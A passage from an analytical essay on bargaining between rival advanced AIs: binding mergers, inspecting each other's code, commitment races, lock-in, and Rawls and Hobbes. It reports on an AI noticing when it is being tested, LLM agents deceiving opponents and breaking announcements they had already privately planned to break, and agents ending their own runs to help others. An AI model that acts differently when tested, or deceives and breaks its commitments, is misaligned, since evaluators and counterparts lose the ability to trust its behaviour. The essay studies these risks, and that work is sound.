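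If B tests A only from outside, by watching how it behaves on a set of test inputs, A can still do what it likes on every other input. Testing therefore deters A only if A can't tell the real handover from a test. Duclaux and colleagues connect this to evaluation awareness, an AI system's ability to notice that it is being tested.

Some transparency is often better than none, though. One simulation used populations of eight short programs that play the prisoner's dilemma, in which programs that earn more become more common. With full transparency, all the sampled populations ended up cooperating. When the programs knew less about each other, cooperation mostly increased with transparency, except in some narrow ranges where transparency was low. This is encouraging for partial inspection, but eight toy programs that mostly can't disguise themselves are an easy case.

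A program that can read another's exact code may still be unable to prove what the other will do. DupocBot, for example, cooperates only if it finds a short proof that its opponent will cooperate. In one pairing, it faces a program that cooperates with everyone except one particular opponent. That program will cooperate with DupocBot because its search for the particular opponent finds nothing. But DupocBot needs a short proof that this search will fail, and logicians don't know whether a short enough proof exists. If it doesn't, DupocBot refuses to cooperate with a harmless partner. An AI that insisted on proof before handing anything over could have the same problem.

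Duclaux and colleagues checked their results by computer, using the proof language Lean. Language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of proof code in about two months, so AI systems are already useful for verification. But the programs Duclaux and colleagues analysed are only a few lines long, and nobody can yet state the conditions a large neural network would have to meet to count as honouring a merger, let alone prove that a network meets them.

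### Experiments with today's AI systems

Language models can read short programs fairly well without formal proofs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and replaced revealing class names. When they also scrambled all the other names in the code, it was right 84% of the time. Later models probably do better. But people wrote these strategies to win a game, not to fool an inspector, and a 16% error rate is already near the level at which cheating becomes worthwhile in a merger.

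In a second experiment, the researchers had agents built on the Kimi-K2 model write programs that played against each other. Each of the ten runs had ten rounds, and before each new round the agents could read their opponent's code from the previous one. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score without deceiving anyone, others to deceive where it helped, and others just to maximise their score. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and they exploited the honest ones only moderately. When the researchers simulated which types would spread, honest and deceptive populations were both stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but the plain score-maximisers took over in a more complicated game about collecting coins.

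Their programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first round and relied more on past behaviour later. Parties to a merger can't rely on behaviour from earlier rounds, because a merger happens only once. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving (2025)* describes a related approach that uses language models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's code, to get around the practical difficulties of formal program equilibrium.

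Other experiments test whether agents keep their promises. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had three leading models play six games over ten rounds. In each round the agents made a private plan, announced what they would do, and then acted. In the conditions with the most deception, the agents had already privately planned to break more than 90% of the announcements they broke. But the same model could be completely honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another. Some models treated announcements as binding and others as cheap talk, which led to unequal payoffs from the start. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), an experiment with six one-shot games, states in its title that frontier models "easily break public promises for self-interest".

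Enforcement seems to help. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas. It compared four remedies in four games: repetition, reputation, a mediator that plays on the agents' behalf, and contracts that make payments depend on what each player does. Contracts and mediators worked best, while repetition produced much less cooperation when agents kept meeting new partners. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), agents negotiated contracts in ordinary language, broke them when it was convenient, and gained less from them than a simple rule of gradual concessions would have. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), which tested contracts ranging from formal to natural language, reports that agents did poorly in asymmetric settings. Rival AIs with a 60-40 balance of power would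 be in such a setting.

In the experiments where contracts worked, the researchers' software made the payments, so the agents relied on a third party that two superintelligent rivals would lack. None of the agents designed a successor, checked one for back doors or gave up any means of fighting.

Checking whether they are identical may be the closest large AI systems can get to reading each other's code. Two copies of the same network can compare their files bit by bit, as Tennenholtz's programs do, without understanding the numbers in them. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports that during the recent OpenAI–Hugging Face incidents, some agents ended their own runs to get information for others, seemingly against their own interests. Those agents had the same developer, so their behaviour is little evidence that rivals with different goals and code would do the same.

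## What a binding commitment leaves of the stability constraint

If the handover works and nothing later can change the successor's terms, the compliance constraint disappears, because nobody is left who could break the agreement. A 50-50 split stays 50-50 even if A, had it survived, would have grown strong enough to win any war.

The entry constraint stays, because either side can still refuse to sign. If A has a 0.6 chance of winning and each side's losses from fighting equal 0.1 of the resource, A's permanent share has to be between 0.5 and 0.7, the same range that Fearon (1995) found for agreements without an enforcer. B can secure half the resource for good with only 0.4 of the power. It can't secure 0.6, because A would get only 0.4 and would rather fight.

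The exception is an A that thinks B deserves 0.6 of the resource. Suppose A values fair terms as highly as an extra 0.15 of the resource. Signing for 0.4 is then worth 0.55 to A, more than it expects from a war. Without a binding commitment, A would stop honouring those terms once its chance of winning passed 0.65, whereas with one B keeps its 0.6 however A's strength or sense of fairness changes.

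### Waiting to sign

Instead of signing, A could fight or wait. Suppose its chance of winning a war will rise to 0.8 next period and stay there. If the two split the resource equally in the meantime, A gets 0.5 now and can later insist on 0.7, which is what a war would then bring it. With δ at 0.95, waiting is worth 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.69 to A. Because A expects to grow stronger, it will refuse any permanent share below 0.69, even though a war today would bring it only 0.5.

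If B would attack while A waits, waiting is worth only 0.5 to A, and A will accept half again. But B would attack only if it preferred to, and here waiting is slightly better for B. Waiting brings B 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.31, and fighting brings it 0.3.

| A's chance of winning from next period on | Value of waiting to A if B lets it wait | Value of waiting to B | What B does | Least that A will sign for now |
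|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (no change) | 0.50 | 0.50 | lets A wait | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.595 | 0.405 | lets A wait | 0.595 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.31 | lets A wait | 0.69 |
| 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.26 | attacks | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.785 | 0.215 | attacks | 0.50 |

A moderate rise improves the terms A can hold out for, but a very large one worsens them, because only a large rise makes B's threat to attack credible. Binding helps most in the last two rows, where the parties would certainly fight without it, and barely helps at 0.8. Each side gets the same on average whether they sign now or later, and if each loses a tenth of a period's yield by staying armed for one more period, signing at once gains them only 0.01 in total.

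If only A knows that it is about to grow, refusing a permanent deal reveals this. Suppose B offers A a permanent 0.55 and A refuses. B must then guess how strong A will become. If B thinks 0.8 and 0.9 are equally likely, it expects about 0.26 from waiting, so it attacks. An A that foresees this will accept 0.55.

### Signing before anyone knows who will be stronger

Some researchers think rivals should sign a deal early, while neither knows which will pull ahead. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026) compares such deals to insurance, which you can buy only before lightning strikes your house. The post summarises *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

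Suppose one of two rivals will be able to insist on 85% next year, and each is equally likely to be that rival. If both have square-root utilities, the gamble is worth the same to each as a certain 43%. Both would gain by signing today for any split between 43-57 and 57-43, but if they wait a year, the stronger one won't sign for less than 85%.

According to finm, deals made in shared ignorance tend to reflect mutual benefit rather than bargaining power. This is true only if each side is equally likely to pull ahead. If A has a 70% chance of pulling ahead, the gamble is worth a guaranteed 58% to A and a guaranteed 30% to B, and the terms will reflect those odds.

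The essay *freeing thucydides* predicts that rival states will use AIs to negotiate and enforce a settlement, in which they give up "hard power" for whatever they can get. It also predicts that small agreements will quickly grow into comprehensive ones, since everyone would rather rule out force permanently than leave the balance of power open to challenge. A side that expects to gain power would prefer to leave the balance open until the others offer it what it expects to have later. One reader objected that as the stakes rise, the rivals may find the uncertainty intolerable and fight.

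### Holding out for permanent terms

Two parties that would both gain by signing today may still delay to get better terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, studied states that first bargain over which agreement to adopt and then must keep it. Patience, which political scientists call a long "shadow of the future", makes agreements easier to keep, but Fearon found that it can also make them harder to reach.

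In his model, only two agreements are possible, and each state prefers a different one. Both hold out until one gives in. Each day of delay leaves a state worse off, but it accepts this because the other might concede. The gain from winning is the difference in value between the two agreements, added up over their whole lifetime. A patient state values that total more highly and minds a day's delay less, so even a small chance that the other side will concede tomorrow is enough to make it hold out.

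If the dispute doesn't end at once, the expected delay is

(x − y) / (r × [G − (x − y)])

where x and y are what one state would get per year from its better and worse agreements, r is the yearly discount rate, and G is what the two gain per year from having either agreement. Suppose A and B are choosing between a share of 0.6 and a share of 0.5 for A, and staying armed leaves A with 0.45 and B with 0.35 until they sign. G is then 0.2, and the expected delay is 1/r. That is 10 years if they discount the future by 10% a year, and 100 years if they discount it by 1%.

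Counting the delay, A expects 0.5 and B expects 0.4, which is what each would get by conceding at once. Together they lose 0.1, which equals the amount in dispute and is half of what they would lose in a war. The loss is the same however patient they are, because more patient parties wait longer but mind each period of delay less.

In Fearon's account, states bargain harder when they expect an agreement's terms to last, and settle faster when its gains will soon end, as when central banks cooperate for a few weeks to support a currency. A binding merger is an extreme case, because its terms last forever and nobody has to worry about cheating.

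Holding out also rewards a different kind of power, the ability to wait without losing much. In another version of the model, neither state knows how much the other loses from the standoff. The prize is worth 1 a year, and each state's loss is between 1 and 2. At a discount rate of 5%, a state with a loss of 1.1 holds out for up to 34 years, one with a loss of 1.5 for 8 years, and one with a loss of 2 gives in at once. An AI that lost little by postponing a merger would have this advantage even if it was likely to lose a war.

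The historical cases fit, though Fearon treats them as a preliminary check. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, negotiators made the key concessions only in 1967, just before the American government's negotiating authority ran out. In 1955 US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy couldn't match American arms production indefinitely and that the United States shouldn't give up this advantage for little in return. Fearon sees the arms race that followed partly as a contest over who would back down.

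The result depends on the parties having only two agreements to choose from. If they know each other's costs and can propose any division, they typically settle immediately in models of this kind. If they don't know the costs, some models predict quick agreement between patient parties and others predict almost endless delay. AIs can divide a resource as finely as they like, which should make agreement easier. But Fearon also cites the economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul, who found that standoffs reappear when parties are unsure of each other's bargaining strategies and can make offers very quickly, as AIs could.

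### Racing to commit first

An AI that can bind itself to a merger can probably also bind itself to a demand beforehand. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat whenever resisting would be worse for it, and threatens others whenever they are likely to give in. Each agent therefore wants to commit before the other does. Kokotajlo compares this to the game Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws out the steering wheel wins, but if both drivers do so, they crash.

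Suppose A can commit to accepting no less than 0.68 and B to accepting no less than 0.48, and that without commitments they would settle at 60-40. These are the payoffs for A and B:

| | B stays flexible | B commits to 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| A commits to 0.68 | 0.68, 0.32 | 0.50, 0.30 (war) |

If B commits and A learns of it in time, A does best to give way, and B gets almost half. The terms then depend on who committed first, within limits set by power. If each chooses without knowing the other's choice, there is an equilibrium in which each commits 80% of the time and they go to war 64% of the time. With demands of 0.64 and 0.44, each would commit 40% of the time and the chance of war would fall to 16%. Larger demands are more dangerous because they leave the other side so little that it loses almost nothing by fighting.

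An agent gives way to the commitments it knows about when it makes its own, so which agent commits "first" depends on what each one knows, not on clock time. An AI could therefore lose the race by working out too early what its rival will do.

Kokotajlo also describes two AIs that commit, long before they meet, to punishing anyone who bullies them. One counts demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard. When they meet, they end up in all-out war. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Rigid enough commitments could start a war over a tiny difference between the two. For example, if A has a 0.6 chance of winning, A has square-root utility, B has linear utility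 and war costs nothing, the Nash solution gives A 47.60% and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it 47.62%.

Kokotajlo thinks even superintelligent agents could fail to avoid this. They would all benefit from learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing sooner, when it knows less. He also thinks drastic commitments are much easier for an AI, which can rewrite its own code, than for a person. He isn't certain that the problem is a big one. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally proposed that an AI could protect itself by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author found a possibly fatal flaw, and then claimed only that the proposal might stop a small clash between commitments from ending in disaster.

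### Mistakes that last as long as the terms

Permanence has its own drawbacks. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals perfectly, and to build institutions that pursue them for millions and perhaps trillions of years. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) explains how this might work. A government could align an AGI with a constitution, give it the means to enforce that constitution, and store copies of it in several places. As the working copies learned and changed, the original could check that they still had the same goals. Two countries could do something similar with a treaty.

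An institution like this would preserve mistakes just as reliably. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the terms of a merger contain an error that wastes half the resource. If the parties could correct it after one period, which accounts for 5% of the total, the expected loss would be 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.25% of the total. If they could never correct it, the expected loss would be 5%, a quarter of the loss from a war.

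Unforeseen cases cause similar trouble. If the terms give each side a list of galaxies and half of B's turn out to be unreachable, B has no remedy. Unjust terms would also last, including those that affect people who never signed. *freeing thucydides* warns that if the AIs were loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries, the leaders of the major powers could permanently expropriate everyone else.

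The parties could allow the successor to change the terms whenever accurate models of both parents agreed. Neither parent could force a change, so their relative power wouldn't affect revisions. This would fix errors that hurt both sides but not an injustice, because the side that benefits from it would refuse.

In the post on grand deals, finm suggests requiring the parties to show that they understand the deal, capping how much of the future they can stake, and allowing a way to void deals that were clearly misconceived when they were made. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied in the comments that the parties could agree on general principles alone and trust wiser successors to interpret them. Any escape clause gives the loser a reason to claim there was a mistake, so somebody has to judge the claim. The successor could do this, but then the deal depends on the quality of its judgement.

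A shorter deal might not avoid the problem. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, uses "lock-in escape velocity" for the way a short period of entrenched power can turn into a longer one. If two AIs merged for ten years, the successor might use that time to make sure it would stay.

### Rawls and Hobbes's sovereign

A binding merger fits neither of Rawls's two categories. It isn't a modus vivendi, because it would survive any shift in the balance of power. But it doesn't have stability for the right reasons either, because no party has to go on supporting it. A might have hated the terms when it signed. Rawls's test is whether a group would still keep the terms after it came to dominate the others, and we can't find that out once a merger binds every party to them.

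Hobbes's sovereign is a closer match. In *Leviathan* (1651), people living in constant fear of each other agree to give all their strength to one man or assembly. The sovereign isn't a party to this agreement, so it can't break it, and the subjects can't withdraw their consent. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls described this sovereign as a mechanism added to a system of cooperation that would be unstable without it. He thought that mutual trust and a shared sense of justice could also make cooperation stable.

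| Arrangement | What keeps the terms in place | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty (modus vivendi) | each side's interests | either side, once its power has grown enough |
| Overlapping consensus | citizens' moral support | citizens who no longer think the terms are just |
| Hobbes's sovereign | fear of the sovereign | rebels who are strong enough |
| Binding merger | the successor's design | nobody |

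Hobbes's subjects survive the agreement, though, and keep some rights. They may defend their own lives, even against the sovereign, and they owe it obedience only as long as it can protect them. The parents in Dai's merger no longer exist, so they have no such rights. Hobbes's sovereign also decides what peace requires, while a successor with fixed weights carries out terms that its makers chose.

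Hobbes thought that promises made out of fear were valid, so a 99-1 division extracted by threat would bind as firmly as any other. But his argument for equal terms works much like the entry constraint. Even if nature had made people unequal, he wrote, they should treat each other as equals, because people who think themselves equal won't make peace on any other terms. If B would refuse anything less than half, A can get peace only by offering half, and A would get no more than that from a war.

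Whether the lack of support is a loss depends on who has to live under the terms. Rawls wanted citizens to be able to justify their constitution to one another. If both parents are gone and the successor rules over nobody, there is no one to justify the terms to. If humans live under the successor, they are like Hobbes's subjects, except that they can't rebel and may never have agreed to anything.

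### Fair weights, or the power of one moment

There is a good case that a binding commitment lets the parties choose fair weights. A fair division has to be inside the self-enforcing range only on the day they sign, however much power shifts afterwards. A and B could agree to an equal split because they think it's fair, and B wouldn't have to worry about how powerful A might become. Neither would have any reason to arm after signing, since more weapons wouldn't bring a bigger share.

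They could also bind themselves to a procedure and leave the weights open. OscarD, commenting on the post about grand deals, suggests that the United States and China could jointly design a superintelligence and let it work out what is good from a curriculum that includes both Western and Chinese texts. Each side presumably thinks it is right, so each would expect the result to favour it. If each thinks there is a 70% chance that the superintelligence will adopt its view completely, each expects a payoff of 0.7, which is more than either A or B could expect from a war. Both would therefore sign, and the side that turned out to be wrong would be permanently bound by the result.

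The case against is that a binding commitment stops power from mattering only by making the balance of power at one moment permanent. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.5 this year, 0.6 next year and 0.8 the year after, and neither side saw this coming. In the first two years B can get a permanent weight of 0.5, but in the third it can get at most 0.3. If A's chance later fell back to 0.5, an ordinary agreement would have to give B at least 0.4 again, while a binding one made in the third year would leave it with 0.3 or less.

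How much this matters depends mostly on the cost of war. If war costs each party 0.1, they have plenty of room for fairness, but if it costs each 0.01, the merger preserves the balance of power almost exactly. At the lower cost, two AIs that care only about their shares could agree on a permanent equal split only while A's chance of winning was between 0.49 and 0.51.
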